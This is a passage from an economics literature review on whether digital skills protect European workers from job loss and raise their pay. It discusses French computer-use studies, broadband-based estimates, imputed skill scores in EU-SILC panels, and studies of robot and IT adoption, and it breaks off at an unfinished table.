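That last point may explain why a British panel gave a different answer. Brian Bell followed about a thousand people born in 1958 from 1981 to 1991, and his results supported Krueger. DiNardo and Pischke suggested that the two countries differed because pay became more unequal in Britain from the early 1980s but not in France. Gollac and Kramarz questioned Bell's method. He had data on computer use only for 1991 and had to assume that nobody used a computer in 1981, which was certainly wrong. They also doubted that the traits that raise a person's pay at 23 are the same ones that raise it at 33. A later British study, by Dolton and Makepeace, found that only some people gained from using a computer, so a single figure for the return may hide large differences between people. On balance, the British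 evidence is more consistent with a real return than the French evidence is, but it comes from weaker data.

### Job loss in France

Entorf and colleagues also found that computer users were protected from job loss as long as bad business conditions did not last too long. The result held after they controlled for possible selection. It is among the most direct European evidence on whether digital skills protect workers from job loss, since most of the literature is about pay.

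Becker's theory, in which a firm keeps workers who produce more than they earn for as long as that margin lasts, could explain why the protection was temporary. French computer users may well have produced more than they earned. Their pay had risen by only about 2%, and fewer than one in ten told surveyors that working on a computer had brought them a recognised grade or a bonus. If they had become much more productive, the firm had reason to keep them through a few bad months. In a long slump the margin disappears, and the firm lets them go too. But the pattern would be the same if managers had given computers to the workers they most wanted to keep.

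The data recorded computer use at work, so the protection may have come from the job rather than the worker's skills. If a firm closes its manual filing department and keeps its computerised one, the computerised department's staff are safer even if the manual filing staff have the same skills. A delay in job loss would also barely show up in a study that compares employment nine years apart, as Richiardi and colleagues' study does. The French result and theirs can therefore both be right.

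French computer users may also have benefited from timing. Gollac and Kramarz describe computing in the mid-1980s as a scarce resource that gave its users a clear advantage. By the late 1990s it had become an ordinary part of work, and employers were starting to treat the lack of it as a handicap. When most colleagues use computers, using one no longer decides who keeps their job.

### How firms chose their computer users

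Kramarz and Gollac (1997), in *L'ordinateur*, call the computer a selection device for both pay and the risk of unemployment. Their planning commission report, which draws on the same research, describes this selection inside firms. Besides statistics, it uses nearly a hundred worker interviews conducted from 1992 to 1994, a 1994 survey of 961 employees, and interviews with managers in about a dozen companies.

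The researchers doubted that computer use carried a large wage premium. If merely using a computer raised pay by 10–15%, workers would have been rushing to take computer courses and demanding that their employers computerise their jobs, and few were. Only half of the computer users had received any special training, and half of those courses took less than a week. Almost all the users interviewed said that the training did not suit their work and that they had mostly learned on the job. This is early support for the learning-at-work interpretation.

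Not everyone learned equally well. Help from family and friends measurably affected who got as far as programming. The best users enjoyed technical things, had time to experiment, and knew whom to ask. These qualities would make somebody useful without a computer too, so pay records cannot easily separate them from digital skill. Computer users were also more likely to have formal appraisals that affected their pay, so their employers had more chances to notice them and, in Altonji and Pierret's terms, learned about them faster.

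Managers sometimes handed out equipment as a reward, and one finance director gave deserving staff more expensive machines. But Gollac and Kramarz do not conclude that firms simply picked the "best" people. Managers in different trades wanted different things from computer users, and workers who collected technical knowledge for its own sake rarely gained much from it, because it went out of date quickly. Those who gained most had mid-level qualifications and used the computer to get a better or more secure position.

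The interviews suggest a weaker link between computer use and job security than the statistics do. A human resources director said that people with skills useful to the company, in any field, had a slightly better chance of staying. A manager in a company with warehouses said that an order picker who did not use the computer was no more likely to lose their job than a colleague who did. Gollac and Kramarz concluded that particular computing skills could make a job more secure, but that simply having a computerised job did not. Even a skill the employer valued highly did not always protect the worker. One accountant, on secondment to a group-wide computer project, received a bonus worth a large part of a year's salary, but her employer already planned to lay her off when the project ended. The interviews covered only a dozen firms, and the researchers suspected managers of playing down the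 risk of unemployment.

### Tested skills and the telephone network

All of these studies measured whether people used a computer. *Returns to ICT Skills* (Falck, Heimisch-Roecker and Wiederhold, 2020) used scores that the earlier researchers lacked, from the OECD's 2011–12 test of problem solving with computers in 19 countries. People with high scores also tend to be good at reading and arithmetic, so the researchers used old telephone networks to find differences in digital skill that were unrelated to general ability.

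West Germany designed its telephone network in the 1960s to give every household a phone. A house's distance from the main network node did not matter for phone calls, but forty years later it mattered for broadband, because beyond a certain distance fast internet required major new investment. Many municipalities went without early broadband because of where engineers had put equipment decades before. People who could not get online fell behind those who used the internet to practise their digital skills.

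The calculation then compares both test scores and pay between places with early broadband and otherwise similar places without it. Suppose people in the places with early broadband score 10 points higher and earn 2% more. If broadband raised their pay only by improving their skills, each point raises pay by 0.2%. This method, called instrumental variables, excludes differences in scores between neighbours, which have other causes.

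For the comparison across countries, the researchers used the reach of each country's old telephone network, which affected how early and how quickly broadband spread. Richer countries had bigger networks and higher pay, so the researchers compared age groups within each country, because comparing countries directly would mislead. The youngest people tested were toddlers when broadband appeared, and the oldest were already reluctant to take it up, so getting broadband early should have improved the skills of some generations more than others.

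Falck and colleagues estimate that an average American worker who reached the digital skill level of the average Japanese worker, the highest in the test, would earn about 8% more. That is close to the gain from another year of schooling in developed countries, and the estimate for Germany was somewhat larger. About two-thirds of the gain came from moving into occupations with more abstract work, such as analysis and problem solving, and less routine and manual work. Workers therefore gained largely by getting different jobs, which suggests that digital skills help people into work more than they keep people in the jobs they have.

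The size of the return is less certain than its direction. In one working paper version, Falck, Heimisch and Wiederhold (2016), the estimated gain across countries is 8% for one standard deviation of skill, and in another it is about 25%. The return applies to people whose skills depended on whether broadband reached them. Falck and colleagues found that these people gained more than the average worker would, possibly because internet skills were scarce when broadband was new. Someone who learns the same skills now, when nearly all of their competitors have them, should expect a smaller return.

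The method fails if broadband raised pay other than by improving digital skills, for instance by making local firms more productive. Falck and colleagues tested for this by allowing for direct effects of broadband within countries and industries, and the return to skills remained. They also found that early broadband was not associated with better reading or arithmetic among people with the same digital skill, so broadband probably wasn't simply reaching abler people. It is harder to rule out that people with broadband found better jobs, whatever their skill, because more vacancies were online.

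Falck and colleagues mention a study by Fairlie and Bahr that used random assignment to remove selection. It followed American community college students from disadvantaged backgrounds, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive computers in 2006. Seven years later, the computers had made no difference to their earnings. However, the students were early in their careers, and by 2006 a home computer was no longer much of an advantage.

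## Linked surveys that follow European workers, 2010–2019

Falck and colleagues had test scores but saw each person only once, so they could not check who later lost a job. EU-SILC follows the same people for up to four years but has no measure of digital skill, so two studies of the 2010s imputed one from traits such as age, education and occupation. Richiardi and colleagues did this for every EU country except Germany, whose usable data begin in 2018. *Breaking Through the Digital Ceiling* (Pichler and Stehrer, 2021) covers nine EU countries and the UK.

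Both studies link digital skills to finding work, or at least certain kinds of work. Neither found a clear overall effect on keeping a job after controlling for the type of job. Both findings are uncertain because the scores were imputed.

### How Richiardi and colleagues scored people

Richiardi and colleagues started with almost 590,000 responses to Eurostat's activities survey for 2015, 2016, 2017 and 2019. Sending email is the easiest of the 22 activities. Half of people whose skill is about 1.6 standard deviations below average would have done it. For writing code, half would have done it at about 2.1 standard deviations above average. Copying files into a folder separates skilled from less skilled people most sharply, while looking up health information hardly separates them.

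The researchers then rescaled the scores to have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and they report their results per standard deviation. One standard deviation is a big difference, roughly the gap between graduates, who average 2.50, and people with at most lower secondary education, who average 1.55. The gap between the Netherlands and Bulgaria is about the same size.

Richiardi and colleagues next predicted each respondent's score from sex, age group, education and status (manual worker, non-manual worker, unemployed, student or otherwise outside the labour force). In a version that pools all the data, reported in an appendix to their working paper, these traits together with country and year explain 36% of the variation in skill. The other 64% is variation among people with the same traits, country and year, and none of it is carried over to EU-SILC.

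As a result, imputed scores vary less than real ones. Their standard deviation is about 0.55 in the Austrian sample that the appendix describes. If the researchers kept the original scale, as the appendix suggests, an odds ratio "per standard deviation" refers to a step almost twice the standard deviation of the Austrians' imputed scores. An odds ratio of 1.44 for that step is equivalent to about 1.22 for a step of 0.55.

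The researchers needed scores for 2010, but the survey covers all 22 activities only from 2015, so they extended the 2015–2019 trend backwards in a straight line. If older people, for instance, learned faster in the early 2010s than later, their estimated 2010 scores are too high.

### Making a decade out of three four-year panels

Nobody stays in EU-SILC for ten years, so the researchers chained together three panels, covering 2010–2013, 2013–2016 and 2016–2019. They worked backwards:

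1. In the 2016–2019 panel, they estimated how people's traits in 2016 relate to whether they had a job in 2019.
2. They applied this relationship to people in the 2013–2016 panel, who had also reported their traits in 2016, and so predicted whether each would have a job in 2019.
3. They estimated how these people's traits in 2013 relate to the predicted jobs.
4. They applied that second relationship to people in the 2010–2013 panel, using their traits in 2013.
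5. They estimated how these people's traits in 2010, including digital skill, relate to the predicted jobs in 2019.

Petra, an invented member of the earliest panel, answers the survey from 2010 to 2013 and then leaves it. Based on her traits in 2013, the model estimates an 82% chance that she has a job in 2019. The computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and records her as employed if the number is below 0.82 and as not employed otherwise. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 100 times and averaged the results.

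The final estimates therefore contain nobody whom the survey observed in both 2010 and 2019. Every outcome for 2019 is simulated from people's traits in 2013. This matters because the chain discards much of a person's history. In the observed data for 2016–2019, having a job at the start multiplies the odds of having one three years later by about 17. In a simulated run for 2010–2019, it multiplies the odds of having one at the end by about 2.5. Some of that decline is real, because people's circumstances change over nine years. But the chain also treats someone who has worked steadily for a decade like someone hired last month if their recorded traits match. If an unrecorded skill makes a worker slightly less likely to lose their job each year, the simulation loses most of that advantage.

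The simulated employment rate also drifts above the observed one. The observed rate in 2019 was 70.4%, but the run described in the appendix gave 73.5% for the middle panel and 75.2% for the earliest. Richiardi and colleagues attribute the gaps to differences between the samples and to chance.

### Strong results for everyone, none for people in work

The table shows the odds ratio for having a job in 2019 per standard deviation of digital skill in 2010, with the lowest and highest values from the 100 runs in brackets.

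| Education | Everyone of working age | People employed in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.44 (1.30–1.74) | 1.00 (0.47–1.96) |
| Medium | 1.45 (1.26–1.67) | 1.19 (0.59–2.03) |
| High | 1.22 (0.93–1.53) | 0.98 (0.52–1.46) |

In the whole sample, the effect of digital skills is clear for people with low and medium education and less certain for graduates. Among people who already had a job, the average effect is close to zero for two of these education groups and modestly positive for the third. Estimates for single countries follow much the same pattern.

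The pattern also appears in the 2016–2019 panel alone, so chaining the panels did not create it. This panel needs no simulation because the survey observed everyone at the start and the end. The odds ratio for people with low education is about 1.40 in the whole sample and 0.89 among those who started in work.

The researchers also tested whether technology in a worker's industry made a difference, using the share of firms' capital that consists of software and databases and the number of robots per thousand employees. Neither had a significant effect on whether people employed in 2010 had a job in 2019. The odds ratios range from 1.03 to 1.08 for software and are almost exactly 1 for robots. The robot result is in line with earlier studies that found little effect of robots on total employment in Europe.

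These null results are less solid than they look, because the files that follow people over time do not record industry. The researchers gave each worker the industry of the most similar person in another part of EU-SILC, matched on sex, year of birth and, where possible, broad occupation and region. A 40-year-old clerk at a bank could easily receive the industry of a clerk at a brewery. Such errors push estimates towards zero.

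The shorter panel also gives weak evidence (significant only at the 10% level) that, between 2016 and 2019, people with low education were less likely to stay in work if they started in an industry where software's share of capital grew faster. People with more education showed no such effect. For people with low education, the effect does not appear over the whole decade. Workers may have lost jobs and found others by 2019, or the simulation may have hidden the effect.

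The income differences are small. Among people with low or medium education who were out of work in 2010, one standard deviation more digital skill was associated with about 2% more growth in income over the decade. Among people in work, it was associated with 1–2% less growth. Richiardi and colleagues suggest that less educated workers with digital skills may have been in jobs that were easier to automate or had weaker unions, and they warn against reading much into effects of this size.

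These figures are for household income, and their published uncertainty is far too low because the simulated incomes lack most of the unpredictable ups and downs of real ones. The same kind of model explains about 12% of the variation in real income changes between 2016 and 2019, but 63–68% of the variation in the simulated changes between 2010 and 2019.

### The researchers' explanation

Richiardi and colleagues attribute the weaker results for people in jobs to learning at work. They don't discuss signalling, and their results don't favour either explanation.

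They also did not observe any learning. They deliberately left out people's skills after 2010 because getting a job can raise a person's skills, so the comparison could have shown the effect of jobs on skills instead of the reverse. That was sensible, but it means they inferred the learning in their explanation from the missing effect among workers.

Their suggestion that the skills of highly educated people became outdated faster has little support. In the run that the appendix reports in detail, the difference between education groups is well within the margin of error, and in the 2016–2019 panel graduates gained slightly more from digital skills than others did. A simpler explanation for the graduates' lower odds ratio, which the researchers also mention, is that nearly all graduates have good digital skills, so these skills don't distinguish one graduate from another.

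The decade may be another reason why people in work seemed unaffected. The consultancy Prognos, which carried out the study for the European Commission with two research centres, notes in its summary, *Study on Poverty and income inequality* (2024), that digitalisation made hardly any significant leaps between 2010 and 2019. Richiardi and colleagues similarly describe cloud computing and the mobile internet as extensions of earlier technology. If few employers changed their systems radically, few workers would have needed digital skills to keep their jobs.

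### No detected effect is not zero effect

Results for people employed in 2010 varied widely between runs. For those with low education, the odds ratios from single runs ranged from 0.47 to 1.96. This range understates the uncertainty because it reflects only the random draws. Every run uses the same people, and a different sample of Europeans would also have given different answers. In the run reported in detail, this sampling error is about as large as the variation between runs.

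Combining the two sources of error gives a plausible range of roughly 0.55 to 1.85 for the odds ratio. For a worker with an 80% chance of still having a job, one standard deviation more skill could mean a chance anywhere from 69% to 88%. The same calculation for everyone with low education gives 1.2 to 1.7, which falls entirely within the first range. Digital skills may well have helped people in work as much as they helped everyone else.

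Richiardi and colleagues inferred the effect on people who started outside work. They did not estimate it separately because the group was small and the model could not be estimated in several countries. They reasoned that the result for everyone is an average of the results for people with and without a job. If so, an odds ratio of 1.44 for everyone and 1.00 for people in work implies a much larger one for people without a job. In the appendix run, about two-thirds of the sample had a job in 2010. On a rough calculation, the odds ratio for the other third would have to be about 3, or about 2 if only half of the less educated had a job. An odds ratio of 3 would raise a 50% chance of work to 75%. That is a large effect for one standard deviation of digital skill, which suggests that the score reflects something else.

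### What a predicted score can measure

The statistical problem is easiest to see in symbols. Suppose researchers predict skill as

predicted skill = g₁ × education + g₂ × age + g₃ × occupation

and then estimate

chance of a job = b × predicted skill + d₁ × education + d₂ × age + d₃ × occupation

The second equation has no unique solution because predicted skill is a combination of the other three variables. Any value of b fits equally well if the d's change to make up for it. Researchers can estimate b only if the prediction uses something that the second equation leaves out, such as another trait or a different way of grouping ages. The estimated "effect of digital skill" is then the effect of whatever they left out.

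Richiardi and colleagues controlled for sex, age, education, region and income in both samples, but they controlled for occupation only in the model for people employed in 2010, because people without a job have none to report. In the imputation, a non-manual worker gets a score about half a standard deviation higher than a manual worker of the same sex, age and education. In the model for everyone, only the skill score reflects this difference. If office workers are more likely than builders to be working nine years later, perhaps because their work wears them out less, that advantage appears as an effect of digital skill. In the model for people in work, the occupation controls account for it. The odds ratio could therefore fall from 1.44 to 1.00 even if digital skills mattered equally to everyone.

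Students are a second problem. They have the highest scores of any group in Eurostat's survey, and in the pooled prediction they score at least 0.6 standard deviations above unemployed people of the same age, sex and education. Most people who were studying in 2010 had left education by 2019, and many had found jobs. If the researchers carried the student category over into EU-SILC, the estimated benefit of digital skills would include part of this ordinary move from university to work. Controlling for age removes only part of this bias, since some 24-year-olds are students and others are at home with a long illness.

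Because of these problems, the study's most quoted finding, the difference between people with and without a job, could come from how the researchers built the comparison. People with better digital skills may still find work more easily, as the theories predict.

### Pichler and Stehrer's month-by-month records

Pichler and Stehrer, economists at the Vienna Institute for International Economic Studies, measured employment better. They used EU-SILC, whose respondents report what they were doing in each month of the previous year, so they could see when somebody stopped working. They studied Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Greece, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden and the UK between 2011 and 2017. They counted a move into unemployment only if a person had worked for at least six months and was then unemployed for at least six. This definition includes Marta, the invoice clerk who spent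 fourteen months out of work, but not a colleague who found a new job after four months.

Their skill measure comes from the OECD's computer-based problem-solving test. They predicted scores from sex, age, education, position in the pay distribution, country and detailed occupation, which explain 29% of the variation among 25,000 employed test-takers. As in the other study, the predicted scores vary less than the real ones and are least accurate for the most and least skilled people. The prediction also leaves out people without a test score, who made up 12% of respondents in Sweden and almost half in Poland.

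The table divides people into thirds by predicted skill and shows the share who made each move in a typical year. The differences between the thirds are large before any adjustment.

| Predicted digital skill | Changed job | Became unemployed for six months or more | Left unemployment for six months or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 10.3% | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| Middle third | 12.8% | 1.7% | 35.0% |
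| Highest third | 14.5% | 0.9% | 38.9% |

The least skilled workers were two and a half times as likely as the most skilled to become unemployed for a long period. But they were also older and less educated, and they worked in different occupations. Pichler and Stehrer added controls in four stages:

| Controls | Effect of skill on becoming unemployed | Standard error | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
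| Sex, age, education | −0.099 | 0.023 | 322,407 |
| Also household circumstances | −0.080 | 0.024 | 276,283 |
| Also pay position and past years in work | −0.019 | 0.020 | 250,670 |
| Also contract type, part-time work and broad occupation | −0.013 | 0.021 | 141,245 |

An effect of −0.099 means that a 10% higher score is associated with an unemployment risk about 0.9 percentage points lower, in a sample where 1.6% of workers become unemployed each year. With all the controls, the reduction is about 0.1 percentage points and not statistically significant.

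Here too, the results don't rule out real protection. The margin of error runs from a reduction of about 0.5 percentage points in the yearly risk of unemployment to an increase of about 0.3. Only 1% of workers in the last sample became unemployed each year, so the data are compatible with a 10% higher score halving the risk. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because Pichler and Stehrer treated the predicted scores as exact and calculated their errors from only ten countries.

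The last stage also drops more than 100,000 observations, and the people dropped became unemployed more than twice as often as those who remain. Some of the difference between the first and last rows may come from studying workers who were less likely to become unemployed. But the biggest change, from −0.080 to −0.019, happens one stage earlier, when the sample shrinks by only a tenth.

In their public summary (2021), which has the same title as the paper, Pichler and Stehrer write that jobs requiring strong digital skills are more secure, but do not mention that the overall effect disappears with full controls. A version of their analysis that allows the effect of skill to change direction gives the claim some support. Among workers in the least digital third of occupations, the risk of unemployment rises with skill up to a score of about 235 and then falls. By their estimates, a worker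 with a score of 280 is about 0.7 percentage points less likely to become unemployed than one with a score of 235, a large reduction given that the average risk in these jobs is about 1.6%.

In the most digital occupations, the same analysis puts the turning point at 303. About 60% of workers in these jobs score below that, and among them more skill goes with a higher risk of job loss. It's hard to see why a slightly better accountant would be more likely to lose her job, so the curves may reflect differences between occupations rather than differences in skill.

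### Moves into more digital jobs

Pichler and Stehrer's clearest results concern the kind of job people find. They ranked occupations by how often workers do tasks such as sending email, using spreadsheets and writing code, and divided them into thirds in each country. Among unemployed people, a 10% higher digital skills score raises the chance of moving into a job in the middle third by about 5 percentage points and into one in the top third by about 6, but lowers the chance of moving into one in the bottom third by about 6. The overall chance of finding work hardly changes, and with full controls the effect is positive but not statistically significant.

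Richiardi and colleagues, by contrast, found that skilled people were more likely to have any job at all. If Pichler and Stehrer are right, digital skills change which jobs unemployed people get more than whether they get one. That would still be valuable, because median pay is 59% higher in the most digital occupations than in the least digital ones, and only 9% of employees have temporary contracts, compared with 22%.

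Employed people with higher scores were also more likely to change jobs, and especially to move into more digital ones. In the survey, 45% of people who changed jobs did so to take or look for a better one, but 28% changed because a temporary contract had ended or their employer had let them go. Some job losses are therefore counted as job changes, because the workers found something else quickly. A new contract with the same employer also counts as a change.

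The ranking of occupations is rough in places. It puts Slovak cleaners among the most digital workers and Czech, Lithuanian and Polish health professionals among the least. This may be because some occupations had few survey answers.

The way the researchers assigned scores is a bigger problem. A person's predicted score changes when their job or pay changes, but Pichler and Stehrer kept only each person's highest score, arguing that workers are more often overqualified for their jobs than underqualified. Suppose that Lukas, a warehouse worker with a predicted score of 255, loses his job and a year later becomes an IT technician, which raises his predicted score to 300. Pichler and Stehrer would assign him 300 for the whole period, including the months before he was hired. Their data would then show an unemployed man with a score of 300 moving into a highly digital job, which would count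 as evidence that digital skills help people get such jobs.

Lukas may have had the skills all along, and employers in IT probably checked. But he would have received the same score if he had learned everything in the new job, so the study cannot separate skills that get people hired from skills they pick up afterwards. For people who were unemployed when first surveyed, the score can only be predicted from a job they found later. People who never worked during the survey get no score and are excluded from the analysis. They include many of the long-term unemployed, for whom governments run much of their digital training.

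### Do controls for contract and pay hide an effect?

There are two possible reasons why the effect in Pichler and Stehrer's table disappears when the controls are added. Perhaps people with high predicted skills keep their jobs because employers value them anyway, and their pay reflects this. In that case the controls rightly remove selection. Or perhaps digital skills got these people better-paid jobs with permanent contracts, and those jobs are safer. Then the controls remove part of the protection that the skills gave them.

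An example shows how the second possibility works. Suppose that 9% of workers with strong digital skills and 22% of other workers have temporary contracts, as in the most and least digital occupations. Suppose also that 1% of permanent workers and 5% of temporary workers become unemployed each year, whatever their skills. The yearly risk is then about 1.4% for skilled workers and 1.9% for the others. A researcher who compares only workers with the same type of contract would find no difference. If digital skills caused the difference in contracts, this comparison would miss their entire effect on unemployment.

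Contract type probably matters less here than pay and work history, since most of the fall came before Pichler and Stehrer controlled for it. Controlling for past years in work is especially questionable. If digital skills have kept someone employed for the last ten years, comparing her only with people who have equally good work records leaves out that benefit.

Occupation raises the same issue for both studies. Falck and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the pay gain from digital skills came from workers changing occupations. If skills also protect people mainly by moving them into safer occupations, a comparison within occupations will miss most of the protection. For example, a training programme that helped warehouse workers become payroll clerks could reduce unemployment without making any of them less likely to lose their jobs than others in the same occupation.

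No single choice of controls solves this. Without controls for pay and occupation, the estimate includes every other advantage of people in good jobs, but adding those controls leaves out an important way skills could help. The true effect could also lie outside the range from −0.099 to −0.013, because pay and occupation went into the predicted score. Once Pichler and Stehrer control for both, most of what remains in the score is the difference between detailed occupations in the same broad group, such as teachers and IT professionals. With each worker's own test score, a researcher could at least compare workers in the same occupation.

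Predicted scores are also a poor way to tell productive skills from signals. Altonji and Pierret could detect employer learning because they had a test result that employers had presumably never seen. Predicted scores, by contrast, are based almost entirely on things that an employer can read on a CV or guess from it, such as age, education and previous occupation. If recruiters prefer younger graduates with office experience because they assume that such people are good with computers, people with high predicted scores will find jobs more easily, whether or not the assumption is correct.

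## Studies of firms and occupations that adopted new technology

A survey of the whole workforce mixes people whose work changed with the many whose work stayed the same. If digital skills protect people mainly when new technology arrives, the average understates the protection for those whose work changed.

Researchers can instead study the industries, firms or occupations that adopted new technology. Richiardi and colleagues tried this with robots and software and found no clear effect, but they had to guess each worker's industry. Other researchers knew the industry or firm, usually from tax, social security or employer records. Most also recorded education, occupation or age, but none measured digital skill. Their studies therefore show much more about what happened to jobs than about whether digitally skilled workers fared better.

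### Robots in German industry

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used the job histories of all private-sector employees in Germany and the number of robots in each of 25 industries from 1994 to 2014. They estimated each local area's exposure to robots from its industries in 1994, because they did not know where the robots were. An area with many car plants counts as heavily exposed, because parts of the car industry added more than 100 robots per thousand workers. German firms may have bought robots for reasons that also affected employment, such as an export boom. The researchers therefore used only the part of the increase in robots that they could predict from robot adoption in the same industries in other rich countries.

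Each extra robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer jobs in manufacturing and about two more in other sectors, mostly services, so total employment hardly changed. The table breaks down the manufacturing loss by where workers were in 1994. It shows the effect of one more robot per thousand workers, as a percentage of the area's manufacturing jobs that year.

| Where the worker was in 1994 | Effect on manufacturing jobs in 2014 |
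|---|---|
| At the same manufacturing plant as in 2014 | +0.17 |
| At another manufacturing plant | −0.25 |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25 |
| In another sector in the same region | −0.05 |
| In another region | 0.00 |
| Out of work | −0.09 |
| Total | −0.47 |

More than half of the loss consists of jobs that young people did not get, while people who already worked in manufacturing account for about a sixth. Fewer of these existing workers found work at another plant, but more stayed at the same one.

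Dauth and colleagues conclude that existing staff faced a lower risk of layoff. Their records show who was still at the plant twenty years later, but not why the others had left. More workers also stay when other factories hire less, because fewer resign to join them. The size of the overall fall in manufacturing jobs is also uncertain. It is not statistically significant under the more cautious of the researchers' two methods for calculating margins of error, although the increase in the number of workers who stayed is.

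About three-quarters of the increase in workers staying at their plant came from people who changed occupation there. Their new occupations typically paid better, employed more graduates and involved more abstract and less routine work. The researchers found no evidence that these workers had gone to university between the two jobs, so they probably learned the new work at the plant.

This is what the conveyor-belt hypothesis predicts. However, the records contain education and occupation but not digital skill, so it is unclear whether plants retrained their existing workers or moved those who were already good with computers and waited for the others to retire. Formal education seems to have mattered little, since robots had similar effects on workers with and without degrees. Staying at the same plant mattered more, as workers who stayed gained from robots, while those who had to leave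 lost a lot of income and did not easily recover it.

Labour law and unions may partly explain why workers stayed. In areas where union membership was above the median, robots increased the number of stayers twice as much as elsewhere. If works councils or dismissal costs force a plant to find new work for its staff, a machine operator with weak digital skills keeps his job too. However, the difference between the two groups of areas is within the margin of error, and strongly unionised areas may differ in other ways.

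The German results also suggest a simpler reason why digital skills might help people find work more than keep it. If firms adjust to new technology mainly by changing whom they hire, skills will matter mostly to job seekers, whether the skills are productive or only a signal. Young Germans seem to have noticed the change, since in more exposed areas the share of people under 30 with degrees grew faster and the share with apprenticeships fell.

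### Robots and job loss across Europe

Germany has many robots and strong job protection, so results could differ in other countries. Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe*, used the EU Labour Force Survey for 16 countries. They estimated how the number of robots in each country and sector relates to a worker's chance of becoming unemployed and an unemployed person's chance of finding work. These outcomes measure job loss and job finding much more directly than whether someone has a job nine years later.

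According to *The Impact of ICT and Robots on Labour Market Outcomes* (Albinowski and Lewandowski, 2022), the next study to use a similar method, Bachmann and colleagues found that robots lowered the risk of job loss and improved the chances of finding work in Eastern and Southern Europe but had little effect in Western Europe. Bachmann and colleagues measured robots rather than skills, so these averages may not show whether some workers lost their jobs because they could not operate the new equipment.

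### Dutch firms that bought robots

In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) used Dutch trade records to identify firms that had imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots since 2009, and tax records to follow the workers until 2020. Only 218 of almost 47,000 industrial firms met this threshold, but they were large and employed about 7% of the workers.

The researchers compared workers whose tasks a robot could take over with everyone else. They identified the exposed workers in three ways: by routine manual work, by occupations involving tasks such as welding or painting, and by low education. After a firm adopted robots, the hourly pay of routine manual workers fell by about 5% relative to similar workers elsewhere, and the pay of other workers rose by about 3.5%.

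But the firms that bought robots had different staff to begin with. In estimates that followed the same people over time, the loss for routine manual workers shrank to about 0.8%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the gain for the others to 1.5%. Within a firm, routine manual workers still fell behind their colleagues by about 2.3%. Workers in jobs that robots could not do earned about 7% more at these firms because of their own characteristics rather than the firm's, and this pattern existed before the robots arrived.

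This resembles the French finding that computer users were well paid before they had computers. In the Dutch case, the selection was between firms, perhaps because firms with good engineers were more likely to buy robots.

When the same workers were followed over time, robots had roughly zero effect on the average worker's chance of still being employed, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point either way. For comparison, about 4.7% of workers at firms without robots became unemployed in the following year, and 3.1% of those at firms with robots. The narrow margin of error makes this null result more convincing than those from the linked surveys. Robots did make continued employment slightly less likely for exposed workers than for their colleagues. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that strict Dutch rules on dismissal prevented larger effects. Existing staff also worked about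 1–2% fewer hours.

Workers at rival firms were at greater risk. When competitors' use of robots rose by one standard deviation, firms without robots cut total hours worked by 6%. Software skills may do little to protect a clerk's job at one of these firms if it loses its customers, but they may help her find another job, possibly with the competitor.

Like the German records, the Dutch ones include workers' occupation and education but not their digital skills. The method also hides some workers who adapted, because Acemoglu and colleagues classified people as exposed if they had held an exposed occupation at any time in the previous ten years. A welder who retrained six years ago and now programs the welding robots still counts as exposed. A one-year window gave similar results, perhaps because few Dutch workers change occupation.

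Other Dutch research, by Bessen and colleagues, covers automation in general, not only robots. Dauth and colleagues report its finding that older workers in particular were more likely to leave firms that invested in automation. In the German study, by contrast, existing staff stayed. The technologies differ, and older Dutch workers may have had weaker digital skills, but they may also have been closer to retirement and more willing to take a severance offer.

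### Personal computers and promotion in France

Robots mostly affect factories, whereas office workers were more likely to get a personal computer. In France, the yearly risk of moving from a job into unemployment rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2 between 1975 and 2002, while computers were spreading. In *IT-Based Technical Change and Job Instability*, Behaghel and Moschion examined whether computers caused this increase.

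Researchers divided France into 348 local areas. The share of people who had finished high school by 1975 was below 9% in the least educated tenth of areas and above 18% in the most educated tenth. Areas with a higher share took up PCs faster, even among workers with the same education. If PCs made jobs less secure, insecurity should have grown faster in the more educated areas.

Behaghel and Moschion found that PCs had no visible effect on moves between employers and tended to reduce moves out of work. They counted early retirement as a move out of work because French firms often used it to cut staff. PCs also increased the share of highly skilled occupations at the expense of less skilled ones, so employers needed different skills but did not replace their staff more often.

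Earlier research on French firms by Behaghel and others found that when firms introduced new IT, their workforce shifted towards higher-level occupations. About two-thirds of that shift came from promotions rather than from people joining and leaving. IT did not increase staff turnover beyond what the firms' growth required.

These results could mean that workers learned digital skills on the job, or that firms selected workers who already had them. A firm that promotes a filing clerk to run its new database may have trained her, or it may have chosen her because she already understood computers. The remaining third of the shift came from hiring and departures, and applicants' existing digital skills could have affected who was hired. Mincer argued in 1989 that firms first hire people with new skills and later train their own staff, once the technology has become routine. If he was right,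 digital skills are most valuable for finding a job while a technology is new.

The evidence is mixed. Givord and Maurin compared French industries between 1982 and 2002 and concluded that technological change had made jobs less secure. In Germany, Bauer and Bender found that new technologies increased turnover among both skilled and unskilled workers. Behaghel and Moschion think that French firms rely more on promotion, whereas German workers more often move between employers within an occupation. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the German robot study, in which workers changed occupations within the same plant, though robots and office computers may require different skills.

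The results from each method could have other explanations. An industry that adopted computers may have lost jobs for another reason, such as foreign competition. An educated city may have had safer jobs because it attracted growing service firms, not because it had more PCs. Behaghel and Moschion's result held when they controlled for several such alternatives, which makes it fairly credible. But they measured education and PC use for whole areas, so their study is weaker evidence about digital skills than the work of Entorf and colleagues, who followed individual computer users.

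### Young and old

Older people do much worse on tests of digital skill. In the OECD's test of problem solving with computers, nearly half of adults aged 25–34 reached one of the two highest levels, compared with 12% of those aged 55–65. If digital skills protect workers, new technology should harm older workers more than younger ones.

Albinowski and Lewandowski, of the Polish research institute IBS, tested this in 14 European countries between 2010 and 2018. They used pay records covering 21 million workers, which firms with at least ten employees report every four years. They calculated the share of each sector's employees in each age group and sex, then estimated how these shares changed when the sector acquired more robots or more ICT capital (computers, telecommunications equipment and software). Like Dauth and colleagues, they used adoption in other countries to separate the effects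 of the technology from local reasons for investing in it.

The table shows the change in each group's share of employment, in percentage points. Daggers mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Group | €1,000 more ICT capital per worker | One more robot per thousand workers |
|---|---|---|
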